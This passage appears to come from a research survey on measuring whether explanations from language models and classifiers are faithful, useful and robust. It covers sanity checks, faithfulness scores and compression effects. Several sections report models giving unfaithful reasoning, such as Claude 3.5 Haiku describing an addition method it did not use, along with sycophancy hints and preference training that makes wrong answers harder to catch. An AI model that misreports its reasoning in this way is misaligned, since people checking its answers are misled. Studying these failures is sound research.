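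An unfaithful explanation can also help people check an answer. Claude 3.5 Haiku did not add 36 and 59 by the schoolbook method it described, but anyone who follows that method can confirm that the answer is 95. Even a false explanation can help. Joshi and colleagues classed as useful an explanation that helped people conclude that Al Capone could have read works from the Harlem Renaissance, although it dated that movement to the late 1600s instead of the early twentieth century.

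None of these experiments compares a faithfulness score for each explanation with the decisions people made after seeing it. Carton, Mei and Resnick come close by varying the source of the highlights. Their full highlights showed the words the model selected, which were the only text it used for its prediction. Their keyword highlights came from a separate, much simpler classifier, so they did not have to match the model's reasons. Participants' accuracy was 52.4% with the full highlights and 51.8% with the keywords, which is not a significant difference. However, the model classified about half of the comments as harmless and highlighted little or nothing in them, so the experiment could easily have missed a modest benefit.

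Palod and colleagues' experiment allows another rough comparison. DeepSeek R1 wrote its reasoning before its answer, so the reasoning could have influenced the answer. A different model, DeepSeek V3, wrote the one-sided arguments afterwards. People judged 60.4% of answers correctly when shown the reasoning and 58.3% when shown the arguments, a difference of about four judgments out of 200.

An older study, *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods* (Nguyen, 2021), measured both automatic scores and people's decisions for the same explanations. Participants saw maps of the parts of a photograph that had influenced an image classifier. The maps' automatic scores correlated poorly with people's accuracy when using the maps. On a hard task of telling dog breeds apart, people with maps did worse than the classifier alone. But not all automatic scores for such maps measure faithfulness,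 so this is only indirect evidence about faithfulness.

Experiments have given little support to the claim that more faithful explanations are more useful, but nobody has tested the claim well. A good test would give people explanations of a model with a known flaw. The explanations would be equally long and clear, but only some would reveal the flaw.

### Are more persuasive explanations more useful?

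If an explanation makes people accept right and wrong answers more often by the same amount $\Delta$, the earlier formula gives a change in accuracy of

$$(2a-1)\,\Delta$$

If an explanation makes people agree with the model more often, whether or not it is right, their accuracy does not improve when half of the model's answers are right. When 90% are right, ten points of additional agreement raise accuracy by eight points, but people could do better still by accepting every answer. This kind of persuasion helps only to the extent that people were wrong to doubt the model.

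Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, tested the effect of persuasive wording. They asked 320 people to predict whether students would pass a course or whether adults earned more than a certain amount. Everyone saw GPT-4o's prediction, and most also saw an explanation that was neutral, somewhat persuasive or extremely persuasive.

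Accuracy did not differ significantly between the groups. People followed the model significantly more often with neutral explanations than with none, and the increase was about as large for wrong predictions as for right ones. GPT-4o was right roughly 70% of the time, so if people followed it five percentage points more often, whether it was right or wrong, their accuracy would rise by only two points. A difference that small could easily go undetected in an experiment of this size.

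Explanations from a model told to be extremely persuasive did not increase agreement further, and people took much longer to decide after reading them. Their exaggerated and manipulative language may have put readers off. The experiment is therefore good evidence about the effects of telling a model to be persuasive, but weaker evidence about explanations that succeed in persuading.

Palod and colleagues' ratings are more informative about explanations that do persuade. When people found the model's reasoning helpful, they accepted 86.7% of its answers and judged 55.8% correctly. When they found it unhelpful, they accepted only 35.6% and judged 66.7% correctly. Most of the answers whose reasoning they disliked were wrong, so their suspicion was often justified. People's opinion of the answer may also affect their opinion of the explanation. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) found that the strongest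 influence on people's trust was whether they agreed with the model's output, even when its reasoning was flawed.

Training a model to write what people prefer may make its errors harder to notice. Zhu, Truong and colleagues measured this with a score that averages a reader's accuracy over four groups of answers:

$$v_{\text{bal}} = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(v_{\text{right, easy}} + v_{\text{right, hard}} + v_{\text{wrong, easy}} + v_{\text{wrong, hard}}\right)$$

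An answer counts as easy if the reader judges it correctly without the explanation, and hard otherwise. A reader who accepts every answer scores 0.5, however accurate the model is. When the readers were language models, the most accurate of the seven models tested tended to have the lowest scores. Training one small model on human preferences reduced the share of its hard wrong answers that readers caught in school mathematics from 71.7% to 60.2%.

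Zhu, Truong and colleagues suspect that this training made the explanations of wrong answers more convincing. Another possibility is that a better model's remaining errors are on harder questions, where any reader would struggle to find them. Rewriting the explanations in a different style did not help, but it did help to add information from outside the original explanation, such as contradictions with the model's other attempts at the same mathematics problem, or the results of a fact check.

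## Whether explanations and their scores hold up under small changes

A doctor who has read one explanation will often apply it to the next similar patient. If the model flagged one patient because of high blood pressure, the doctor will expect the same reason for another patient with almost the same record. Subhash and colleagues warn that this expectation can lead to wrong decisions, because an explanation can change a lot when the input hardly changes. Papers use the word "robustness" for at least three different properties:

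- An explanation stays similar when the input barely changes.
- An explanation changes when the model changes.
- A score stays similar when researchers change an incidental detail of how they measure it.

### Small changes to the input

Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019), in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations*, measure the largest change in an explanation that a small change in the input can cause. Let $E(x)$ be the list of importance scores for input $x$, and let $r$ be the largest change that counts as small:

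$$\text{maximum sensitivity} = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \|E(x') - E(x)\|$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola (2018), in *On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods*, divide by the size of the change in the input:

$$L(x) = \max_{\|x'-x\| \le r} \frac{\|E(x') - E(x)\|}{\|x' - x\|}$$

Suppose the explanation for one patient gives blood pressure a score of 0.6 and age a score of 0.2. For a patient at a distance of 0.10, the scores are 0.3 and 0.6, so the explanation has changed by $\sqrt{0.3^2 + 0.4^2} = 0.50$. For a patient at a distance of 0.02, they are 0.6 and 0.4, a change of 0.20. If these are the only two neighbours, maximum sensitivity is 0.50 and comes from the more distant patient. The ratio $L$ is 0.20 / 0.02 = 10 and comes from the nearer patient, so $L$ is better for detecting sudden changes. Both measures depend only on the one neighbour that gives the largest value, so some researchers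 prefer the average change, which is 0.35 here.

For data that cannot change gradually, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola compare each input only with nearby real examples from the test set. The same could be done with text, where even one new word is an abrupt change.

One experiment compared explanations for a photograph of a dog and a slightly altered copy that people could hardly tell apart. The network classified both as a bull mastiff, with probabilities of 0.7308 and 0.7307, but the explanations highlighted very different pixels. Methods that query the model on altered inputs, such as LIME, were generally less stable than methods based on gradients.

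Low sensitivity alone doesn't make an explanation good. A method that always highlights the first word of a review has a sensitivity of 0, the best possible, but gives no information about the model. Yeh and colleagues make this point about constant explanations in general.

A faithful explanation should also change abruptly if the model does. Suppose a bank's model considers only income for applicants under 25 and only debt for everyone else. The day before an applicant turns 25, the correct scores are 1 for income and 0 for debt, and the next day they are swapped. The explanation changes by a Euclidean distance of 1.41, and one that changed less would be wrong on at least one of the two days. The model might even give the same probability on both days, so an unchanged output does not prove that the explanation should stay the same.

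Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola think an explanation's purpose determines how stable it should be. Someone debugging a model wants to know about every influence, including erratic ones, while someone using the model to learn about a disease needs the influences that hold across similar patients.

Stability and fidelity can improve together. Yeh and colleagues averaged each explanation over noisy copies of the input. For plain gradients on handwritten digits, this lowered sensitivity from 0.86 to 0.23. It also lowered infidelity, the average squared gap between the output change that the scores predict and the real one, from 4.12 to 1.84. For gradients multiplied by the input on ordinary photographs, averaging halved sensitivity but only lowered infidelity from 0.25 to 0.24. On the same photographs, the explanation with the lowest infidelity (0.04) had the highest sensitivity (1.33), so anyone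 choosing the most stable explanation would have rejected it. Its low infidelity was expected, because the researchers had designed it to minimise infidelity.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) concludes that the real conflict is between describing the model at one point and describing its average behaviour over a neighbourhood. These descriptions differ for the bank's model, because averaging over ages just below and above 25 would give income and debt half the credit each, which is wrong for every applicant.

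### Randomising the model

Suppose a method for film reviews simply highlights every adjective. The highlights look sensible, but they would stay the same if someone replaced all of the classifier's weights with random numbers. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, used this idea to check methods that highlight the important pixels of an image:

1. Compute the highlights with the trained network.
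2. Replace the weights of the last layer with random numbers, then those of the layer before it, and so on down to the first.
3. After each replacement, compute the highlights again and compare them with the originals.

If the highlights hardly change even when the network can no longer classify anything, they cannot depend much on what the network learned. Another version of the check compares the trained network with one trained on shuffled labels.

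Plain gradients passed, as did GradCAM, which uses the network's last convolutional layer to find important regions. Guided BackProp, which discards negative values while computing gradients, failed because its highlights stayed almost the same even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using the network.

For some methods, the result depends on how one compares the highlights. After the researchers randomised several layers, Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of a bird, but the signs of its scores were unrelated to the original signs. When Yeh and colleagues randomised only the last layer of another network, the rank correlation for this method was 0.18 if they counted the signs and 0.61 if they ignored them.

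Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, later argued that even a good method could fail the randomisation check. A typical test image contains one object in the centre, and a random network may respond to that object too, so the method could highlight it both before and after the randomisation. Yona and Greenfeld added shapes to images of digits and trained one network to identify the digit and another to identify the shape. Guided BackProp highlighted the correct object for each network, and its highlights for a random network looked different. It therefore passed, but so did plain gradients, which led them to doubt that the check can separate good methods from bad ones.

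Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, object that random-noise highlights get the best possible result on these checks, since they never resemble the originals. They also argue that randomising the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact. If the lower layers ignore a patch of grass, the upper layers can't respond to it, and a faithful explanation should leave it unhighlighted both before and after randomisation. In their tests, Guided BackProp did better than plain gradients at identifying the regions whose removal changed the output.

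The argument about lower layers does not explain why Guided BackProp's highlights persisted when every weight was random, although Yona and Greenfeld's argument might. Failing the randomization test is strong evidence against a method only if the trained and random networks should have different highlights on that task. Passing it shows little more than that the method does not ignore the model.

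Researchers still use the check. In *Keeping Parts Honest* (2026), randomising part of an image classifier reduced the rank correlation between old and new explanations from 1 to 0, while accuracy fell from about 92% to 1.5%. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) treats it only as a supplementary test. After randomisation, one method's highlights were almost identical to the originals by two similarity measures (0.99 and 1.00) but much less similar by a third (0.45 to 0.56).

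The check also works on scores. Researchers score a description of a feature inside a language model by how well another model can use it to predict when the feature is active. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) found that descriptions of features in randomised models scored much like those for trained models. A high score is therefore weak evidence that a description captures anything the model learned.

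### Changes to the measuring procedure

The way researchers remove words can change whether an explanation is judged faithful. In *ICE*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) kept the highlighted fifth of each text and either deleted the other words or replaced them with words from other examples. They counted how often the highlights preserved the prediction better than the same number of random words. In their illustration, the highlights "gorgeous" and "seductive" beat 92% of the random sets when the other words were deleted, but 68% when they were replaced.

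They tested seven language models on four tasks, using highlights based on attention weights:

| Model and task | Deletion | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, entailment | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama 3.2, long film reviews | 71.3% | 91.8% |
| Qwen 2.5, entailment | 77.3% | 77.5% |

In 5 of the 28 combinations of model and task, the choice of procedure moved the result across the 55% threshold that Basu and Chakraborty require as evidence of faithfulness. Most gaps on short texts were small, with a median of 1.7 percentage points. Basu and Chakraborty consider the evidence strong when both procedures agree. This seems a little generous, because "gorgeous a seductive an" is no more natural than "gorgeous seductive", so unnatural text could distort both results. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) points out that language models may also refuse to answer an oddly altered input, or answer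 from general knowledge.

Prompt wording matters more in some studies than in others. Mayne and colleagues tried three wordings with Qwen3-32B and got normalised simulatability gains of 27.4%, 29.9% and 26.3%. The differences were not significant, but the 3.6-point spread is not negligible, because the averages for their five model families spanned a range of only 5.7 points.

Changing the procedure a prompt asks for has larger effects than rephrasing the prompt. *Necessary or Sufficient?* compared letting models name the important features in their own words with making them choose from a list. With the list, a measure of variation in the features' ranks fell from 0.929 to 0.235 on the advisor task and from 0.858 to 0.240 on the risk task. Some of the original variation was probably only in the names. In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, telling a model to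 identify the important words before editing an input made its edits smaller and more like people's edits, but less faithful.

In *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026) asked three language models whether pairs of records described the same thing, such as a camera, and which words or fields had mattered to their answers. They used a plain prompt, one with ten solved examples, and one that asked for reasoning first. Across ten datasets, the explanations were often unstable and only weakly faithful.

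Chance in training also affects explanations and their scores. Human rationales' fidelity scores can drift during training after accuracy has settled, and Loncour, Bogaert and Standaert (2026), in *Sensivity of LLMs' Explanations to the Training Randomness*, found that word importance varies between finished models. They trained 200 copies of a classifier with different random seeds and compared explanations from equally accurate copies that made the same predictions. When the task was to tell sentences containing "John" from sentences containing "James", the explanations were nearly identical. When the second class contained neither name, the average correlation between explanations for that class fell to about 0.7, presumably because no particular word identified it. The copies may have relied on different words, in which case the explanations were right to differ, but each one describes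 only the training run it came from.

### Changes in who judges and what counts

Studies of planted hints need a rule for deciding whether a model's reasoning acknowledges the hint. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (Young, 2026) applied three rules to the same 10,276 pieces of reasoning by 12 models, all from cases where the hint had changed the answer. Matching fixed phrases gave an acknowledgement rate of 74.4%. Adding a panel of language models for the unmatched cases raised it to 82.6%. The rate was 69.7% when Claude Sonnet 4 judged whether the hint was a reason for the answer and not just mentioned.

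The gap was widest for hints meant to elicit sycophancy, at 97.3% with the panel and 53.9% with Claude. Qwen3.5-27B ranked first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude. Much of this disagreement is about what to measure, since mentioning a professor's opinion is different from stating that the answer was based on it. DeepSeek-R1's rate was 94.8% with the panel and 74.8% with Claude. Both are far above the 39% from an earlier experiment, but that experiment also used different prompts and another version of the model.

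Rankings can also depend on which cases a study includes. *Correctness Conditioning as Selection in Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Evaluation* (2026) derives the conditions under which counting only correct answers reverses a ranking. Suppose 60% of model A's reasoning is faithful and 70% of model B's. If A is right in 90% of its faithful cases and 30% of its unfaithful ones, then 82% of its correct answers have faithful reasoning. If B is right 80% of the time whether or not its reasoning is faithful, B's figure stays at 70%, so A ranks above B.

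### Models stored at lower precision

Developers often compress a model through quantization, which stores its weights with fewer bits. The compressed model gives similar answers, but test results for the original's explanations may not apply to it. In *Can Large Language Models Still Explain Themselves?*, Wang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026) compared six Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 models (7 to 72 billion parameters) with their 4-bit and 8-bit versions on five datasets.

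They scored the quality of written explanations by their similarity to human ones and by the errors another model found in them. They tested faithfulness in two ways. The first was to plant a bias, which a faithful explanation should reveal. The second was CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the input contributed to the answer and to the explanation (1 is the best score). They also had the models edit inputs to change their own answers, and measured whether the edits succeeded, how fluent the edited inputs were and how large the edits were.

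The average losses were modest, at up to 4.4% for quality and 3.9% for faithfulness. Ratings of trustworthiness and coherence by 48 people fell by up to 8.5%. Ratings by language models did not correlate significantly with the human ratings, so they could not have replaced the human ratings.

The averages hide some very large changes, as in these results for Qwen2.5-14B:

| Version | Faithful on planted bias, e-SNLI | CC-SHAP, e-SNLI | Faithful on planted bias, health claims | CC-SHAP, health claims |
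|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full precision | 90.0% | 0.819 | 94.3% | 0.804 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 41.8% | 0.895 | 49.4% | 0.900 |
| bitsandbytes, 4-bit | 91.0% | 0.832 | 95.1% | 0.797 |

GPTQ and bitsandbytes are two ways of compressing a model. Only one of these 4-bit versions did badly, so the cause is probably specific to that version rather than low precision in general. CC-SHAP would not have revealed the problem, because its score improved. The bitsandbytes 4-bit version of Llama 3 70B showed the opposite pattern on e-SNLI, where CC-SHAP fell from 0.741 to 0.278 while the planted-bias result fell only from 87.0% to 83.4%. Wang and colleagues sensibly recommend testing explanations for each intended use.

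### A shift in the inputs

The theorem in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* concerns a change in which inputs are common. It treats an explanation as a simplified model that makes its own predictions, and compares it with the true relationship in the data. It makes three assumptions:

1. The error on any single prediction has an upper limit.
2. On the original data, the explanation's average error differs from the true model's by at most a small amount $\varepsilon_0$.
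3. On some group of inputs, the explanation's error is larger than the true model's by at least $\delta$ on average.

Now mix the original data with additional inputs from that group, so that the additions make up a share $\lambda$ of the total. The explanation's excess error is then

$$\text{excess error} \ge \lambda\delta - \varepsilon_0$$

The guaranteed error grows with the shift. The true model's average error can also change, but by at most $\lambda$ times the upper limit.

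The proof also works with a trained classifier in place of the true relationship, if "error" means disagreement with the classifier. Suppose the explanation is that the Spielberg classifier follows the reviewer's opinion of the ending, and this is wrong only for Spielberg films with bad endings, which account for 2% of reviews. Then $\varepsilon_0$ is 0.02 and $\delta$ is 1. If the new mixture is 90% original data and 10% added reviews of such films, the theorem guarantees disagreement on at least 8% of reviews, and the actual figure is 11.8%.

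The theorem does not identify which inputs the explanation fails on, or show that real data will shift towards them. In this example, a shift of 1% would guarantee nothing, and a shift away from such reviews would make the explanation look better. The theorem is a reason to search for inputs on which an explanation fails, but it does not estimate how often the explanation will fail in practice.

### What to report

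A study that claims its explanations or scores are robust should report at least:

- how much the explanations change under small changes to the input, next to how much the model's output changes, with a constant explanation for comparison;
- how much they change when the model's weights are random, on a task where the correct explanation should differ, using more than one measure of similarity;
- fidelity scores for at least two ways of removing words, with random rationales of the same length;
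- the range of results over several prompt wordings and, where the researchers train the model, several random seeds;
- the exact rule or prompt for any judgement about an explanation, and which cases the study left out;
- results for the version of the model that people will use, including its numerical precision, and for inputs from the population it will serve.

A team that cannot do all of these runs should start with those that vary the removal method and the judging rule. Changing either one moved some results by more than 40 percentage points, whereas rewording the prompt moved Mayne and colleagues' results by less than four.

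## Why the measures disagree and how to combine them

Even careful measurements can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Suppose a model gives its predicted class a probability of 0.9 if the input contains both of the words *a* and *b*, or both *c* and *d*, and 0.1 otherwise. The input contains all four words. Two possible rationales score as follows:

| Rationale | Probability, rationale alone | Sufficiency | Probability, rationale removed | Comprehensiveness |
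|---|---|---|---|---|
| *a*, *b* | 0.9 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| *a*, *c* | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.8 |

Both scores are correct. The words *a* and *b* are enough for the prediction, but removing them doesn't change it because *c* and *d* are also enough. Removing *a* and *c* breaks both pairs, but those two words alone aren't enough for the prediction. So no two-word rationale scores well on both measures.

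Similar reversals occur with trained networks. Chan, Kong and Liang (2022), in *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods*, compare four explanation methods on the review "A cop story that understands the medium amazingly well". LIME came last on sufficiency, and a method that deletes one word at a time came first. The two swapped places when the score was the share of top-ranked words one has to delete before the predicted class changes. Barr, Fatsi and colleagues (2023), in *The Disagreement Problem in Faithfulness Metrics*, describe similar conflicts for tabular data. The two faithfulness scores that Dhaini and colleagues used conflicted on about half of the explanations.

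### Three choices behind every score

Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight faithfulness scores in a common form to find out where they differ. Their scheme covers highlighted features and importance scores, and only tests that leave the model itself unchanged. Each score requires three choices:

1. which altered inputs to compare with the original;
2. which response from the model counts in the explanation's favour;
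3. how to combine the results of the comparisons.

They write this as a "faithfulness functional":

$$\text{faithfulness}(e) = \mathcal{A}_{\omega \sim \nu}\big[\ell(\omega)\big]$$

Here $e$ is the explanation, $\nu$ is the distribution of the comparisons $\omega$, $\ell$ rates the model's response to each comparison, and $\mathcal{A}$ combines the ratings, usually by averaging them.

One of the eight is Yeh and colleagues' infidelity, which compares the output changes that the importance scores predict with the real ones. If $\phi$ is the list of importance scores, $I$ a change to the input $x$, and $f$ the model's output, then

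$$\text{infidelity} = \mathbb{E}_{I}\Big[\big(\phi^\top I - [f(x) - f(x - I)]\big)^2\Big]$$

Lower is better. The three scores fit into the scheme like this:

| Score | Altered inputs | Favourable response | Combination |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | The rationale alone | The probability stays high | A single comparison |
| Comprehensiveness | The input without the rationale | The probability falls | A single comparison |
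| Infidelity | Many changes from a chosen distribution | The output changes by the predicted amount | Mean |

Even with the same formula, the result depends on which altered inputs researchers use. In the four-word model, deleting any one word leaves a complete pair, so the output doesn't change. If researchers delete one word at a time, the explanation with the lowest infidelity therefore gives every word an importance of 0. If they delete two words at a time, four of the six possible deletions lower the probability by 0.8, and the explanation with the lowest infidelity gives every word an importance of 0.27.

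Shanklin and colleagues also constructed a single model and input on which each of the three scores prefers a different explanation. Adding a feature never lowers this model's output, so the conflict does not depend on erratic behaviour. Each explanation assigns importance to four features, and its top two form the rationale. The table rescales their figures so that the output on the full input is 1:

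| Importance of the four features | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 0 | 0.05 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 0.064 | 0.35 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 0.070 | 0.30 | 0.95 |

The explanation in the top row predicts exactly how far the output falls when any one feature is removed. But keeping only its two most important features preserves almost none of the output.

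### An incomplete requirement or bad instruments

There are several possible reasons for such conflicts. Researchers might have different concepts of faithfulness, they might share a concept but make it precise in different ways, or they might be measuring the same thing with different errors. Shanklin and colleagues think that most of the conflict comes from making a shared concept precise. Their argument is roughly this:

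1. Faithfulness is a kind of accuracy, and one can only check the accuracy of a definite claim.
2. Highlighted words do not amount to a definite claim. Highlighting *a* and *b* could mean that these words are enough for the prediction, or that the prediction depends on them.
3. The purpose of the explanation has to settle which claim it makes, and different purposes settle it differently.

On this view, researchers should choose the faithfulness score that tests what users will take the explanation to mean, because there is no single true score.

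The rival view is that some scores are bad measures. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues, in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, dramatically raised a model's sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores without changing its predictions or explanations on ordinary test inputs. This is possible because both scores depend on how the model treats fragments of text, which ordinary use may never involve. The scores do correctly describe the altered model's response to fragments, as Shanklin and colleagues could reply, but the higher scores don't help a user who wants to know why the model classified a complete review as it did.

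The case against the measures is stronger for reasoning written before an answer. In *Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness*, Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva (2026) designed 13 tasks in which the output reveals which intermediate steps the model must have carried out. This gave them correct labels for 3,066 pieces of reasoning by ten models. Most of the scores they tested did little better than chance at separating faithful reasoning from unfaithful. The best score ranked a faithful piece above an unfaithful one 70% of the time, and the best score for single steps did so 59% of the time. Neither did well across different settings, and performance fell on longer reasoning. Mayne and colleagues likewise consider existing faithfulness scores unsuitable for the most capable models.

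Shanklin and colleagues' analysis does not cover written reasoning, so these results do not refute it. Some of the scores may also have measured something different from what the labels record, since reasoning can describe a computation accurately without influencing the answer. Whatever the cause, such scores are poor tests of whether the reasoning is an accurate description.

Another way to examine the disagreement is to train a model to do better on one score, which should usually improve the others if they all measure the same quantity. In *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) had three small models write several pieces of reasoning for each question, then trained them to prefer the one that did best on a chosen score. The researchers used four tests that alter the reasoning by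 cutting it short, adding a mistake, rewording it or replacing it with filler.

Training on one of these tests improved the result on another in 45 of 72 cases on school science questions and 51 of 72 on logic questions. If the tests had nothing in common, we would expect about 36 in each set. Sun and colleagues conclude that the tests measure related but distinct properties. But noisy measurements of a single property could produce a similar pattern, so we can't tell from this experiment which view is right.

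They also used a test that changes the model instead of the text. It makes the model unlearn the knowledge behind one step of its reasoning and checks whether the answer changes. Training on this test improved the other scores more consistently, in 47 of 55 cases.

It is more useful to check whether two scores disagree when they are meant to test the same claim. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness test different claims, so their disagreement about *a* and *b* is harmless. But Basu and Chakraborty's two ways of removing words were both meant to show whether the highlighted words preserve a prediction. Where they gave very different results, at least one result is misleading. Shanklin and colleagues allow that the removal method may be part of the claim in some settings and a source of measurement error in others.

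### Testing a score against random explanations

Chan and colleagues introduced diagnosticity, the test that Zhao and Aletras later used for soft erasure. Write $u \succ v$ if explanation $u$ really is more faithful than $v$, and $u \succ_F v$ if score $F$ ranks it higher. The diagnosticity of $F$ is then

$$D(F) = P(u \succ_F v \mid u \succ v)$$

Since nobody knows for certain which explanation is more faithful, Chan and colleagues paired explanations from established methods with random importance scores. They proved that if the established method's explanation is the more faithful one with a probability above $1-\varepsilon$, the resulting estimate is off by less than $\varepsilon$. For each of three datasets and two networks, they used 8,000 pairs. These are the averages for BERT, with the average number of times the model has to run to score one explanation:

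| Score | Diagnosticity | Model runs |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehensiveness | 76.7% | 5 |
| Sufficiency | 73.6% | 5 |
| Whether the probability rises in line with importance as words are added | 73.3% | 87 |
| Share of top words to delete before the class changes | 67.6% | 39 |
| Whether deleting more important words lowers the probability more | 66.9% | 87 |
| Whether the class changes when the top word is deleted | 8.1% | 1 |

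Chan and colleagues recommend comprehensiveness and sufficiency because they did well and take little compute. The last score got only 8.1% because deleting one word seldom changes the predicted class, so the two explanations usually tie, and a tie counts as a failure. The low figure therefore doesn't mean that this score tends to rate random explanations higher. Scores based on probabilities avoid most ties.

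The test has two weaknesses. It favors comprehensiveness, because one of the established methods ranks words by how far the probability falls when each is deleted, which is very close to what comprehensiveness measures. Beating random numbers is also easy, whereas a developer usually has to choose between two serious methods.

The set-up also matters a great deal. When Zhao and Aletras ran the test with other explanation methods and partly different datasets, the normalised forms of both scores fell below 50%. Their soft comprehensiveness separated DeepLift from random scores 56.1% of the time, the highest rate for any explanation method. Ordinary comprehensiveness did so 37.2% of the time, the second-lowest rate.

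### Testing a score with edited models

Written explanations need a different test, because a random string of words is not a plausible explanation. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit the facts stored in a model so they can tell which explanation is faithful. For the question "Is Rihanna a singer?", they edit one copy of a model to represent Rihanna as a researcher and another to represent her as a lawyer. Both copies should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is faithful for the first copy and unfaithful for the second, so a good score should rank it above "Rihanna is a lawyer" when applied to the first copy. Zaman and Srivastava define a score's causal diagnosticity as the share of such pairs it ranks correctly.

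In the main experiments, the "edit" is a sentence in the prompt that states the new fact. The table shows results for Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B on checking facts and on counting how many objects in a list belong to a category, where guessing would give 0.5:

| Score | Facts, Qwen | Facts, Gemma | Counting, Qwen | Counting, Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting the reasoning short | 0.752 | 0.416 | 0.468 | 0.286 |
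| Replacing it with filler | 0.824 | 0.280 | 0.432 | 0.266 |
| Adding a mistake | 0.493 | 0.405 | 0.579 | 0.417 |
| Rewording it | 0.561 | 0.563 | 0.609 | 0.581 |
| CC-SHAP, on reasoning | 0.559 | 0.598 | 0.539 | 0.506 |
| Simulatability | 0.013 | 0.077 | 0.011 | 0.011 |
| Inserting a word in the input | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The rewording score was the most dependable. It was significantly better than chance in five of eight combinations of model and task, though usually by a small margin. On questions that require several steps, no score was significantly better than chance.

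The scores near zero again come from ties, because simulatability and word insertion only give a few possible values. When Zaman and Srivastava replaced yes-or-no results with changes in probability, the filler test's figure for Qwen on facts rose from 0.008 to 0.824. This increase overstates the benefit, since breaking every tie at random would have raised the figure to about 0.5.

The main objection is that an edited model may repeat the new fact but still rely on what it learned before the edit, which would make the supposedly faithful explanation wrong. Zaman and Srivastava checked whether the faithful explanation was less surprising to each edited model than the unfaithful one. It nearly always was on the fact-checking task, but less than half the time on a task about analogies between countries and capitals. The analogy results are therefore hard to interpret, including CC-SHAP's 0.318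 with Qwen and 0.939 with Gemma. The fact-checking result is only weak evidence that the edits worked, because a sentence that repeats the prompt will be unsurprising whether or not the model used it to answer.

The scores also depend on how the model is edited. Changing Qwen's weights instead of its prompt lowered the filler test's score on facts from 0.824 to 0.459, and the score for cutting the reasoning short from 0.752 to 0.484. Both scores were also near 0.5 when the model wrote the explanations itself. Zaman and Srivastava report a correlation of 0.91 between the two ways of editing on this task, but this comes from the two scores that are near zero either way. Without them, the correlation is slightly negative.

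### Reasons for refusing credit

No score does best on every test, so the choice must depend partly on the setting. Shanklin and colleagues examine a setting where the law requires an explanation. A US lender that refuses someone credit must send an adverse action notice with the principal reasons. According to the official interpretation of the rules, these reasons must "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". Lenders must include every principal reason, but they need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A 2026 revision of the regulation kept the notice requirement.

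Nair and colleagues at the bank Wells Fargo proposed a procedure for choosing the reasons. It groups the applicant's data into factors, such as credit history. It then swaps these for the factors of an approved reference applicant, one at a time and in every possible order, and averages how much swapping each factor changes the predicted risk of default. The notice names the factors with the largest averages. Shanklin and colleagues prove that this amounts to ranking notices by a faithfulness score. The score is high if the predicted risk tends to fall further when more of the factors named in the notice are swapped.

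The setting gives good grounds for choosing one reference over another. Suppose the risk score rises by 0.3 for every ten percentage points of available credit that an applicant is using, and by 0.2 for every missing year of credit history. The applicant uses 80% and has three years of history:

| Reference applicant | Credit used | Years of history | Contribution of credit used | Contribution of history |
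|---|---|---|---|---|
| Barely approved | 50% | 5 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| Very strong | 30% | 15 | 1.5 | 2.4 |

With the very strong reference, the notice would list the short history first, although people with only two more years of history get approved. The notices are partly meant to show applicants where they fell short, and one of the regulation's examples uses applicants at or slightly above the passing score. Shanklin and colleagues therefore favour a reference close to the threshold. Nair and colleagues' procedure allows such a reference, but their illustration uses a favourable profile, at the 75th percentile of each factor.

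Knowing the setting is not enough to decide how to treat factors that work together. In an example from Shanklin and colleagues, a short credit history and heavy credit use together raise the risk score by 4, but neither raises it alone. Late payments raise it by 3 and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The procedure splits the 4 equally, giving 2 to each factor, so a notice with two reasons names late payments and inquiries. But correcting either the credit history or the credit use would lower the score by 4, more than correcting late payments or inquiries would. If the credit-use entry was a mistake, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

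Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would fix that example but fail when two factors are bad and either is enough to trigger a penalty. Correcting only one would change nothing, so neither would appear in the notice, even though together they caused the penalty. The same problem arises with the words *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the law's phrase "principal reasons" does not resolve it.

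### Why an average hides failures

Averaging sufficiency and comprehensiveness gives a single score that makes it easier to choose between explanations, but it can hide how they fail. In the four-word model, the rationale containing *a* and *b* has a sufficiency of 1.0 and a comprehensiveness of 0.0, while the one containing *a* and *c* has 0.2 and 0.8. Both average 0.50, although the first fails on comprehensiveness and the second on sufficiency.

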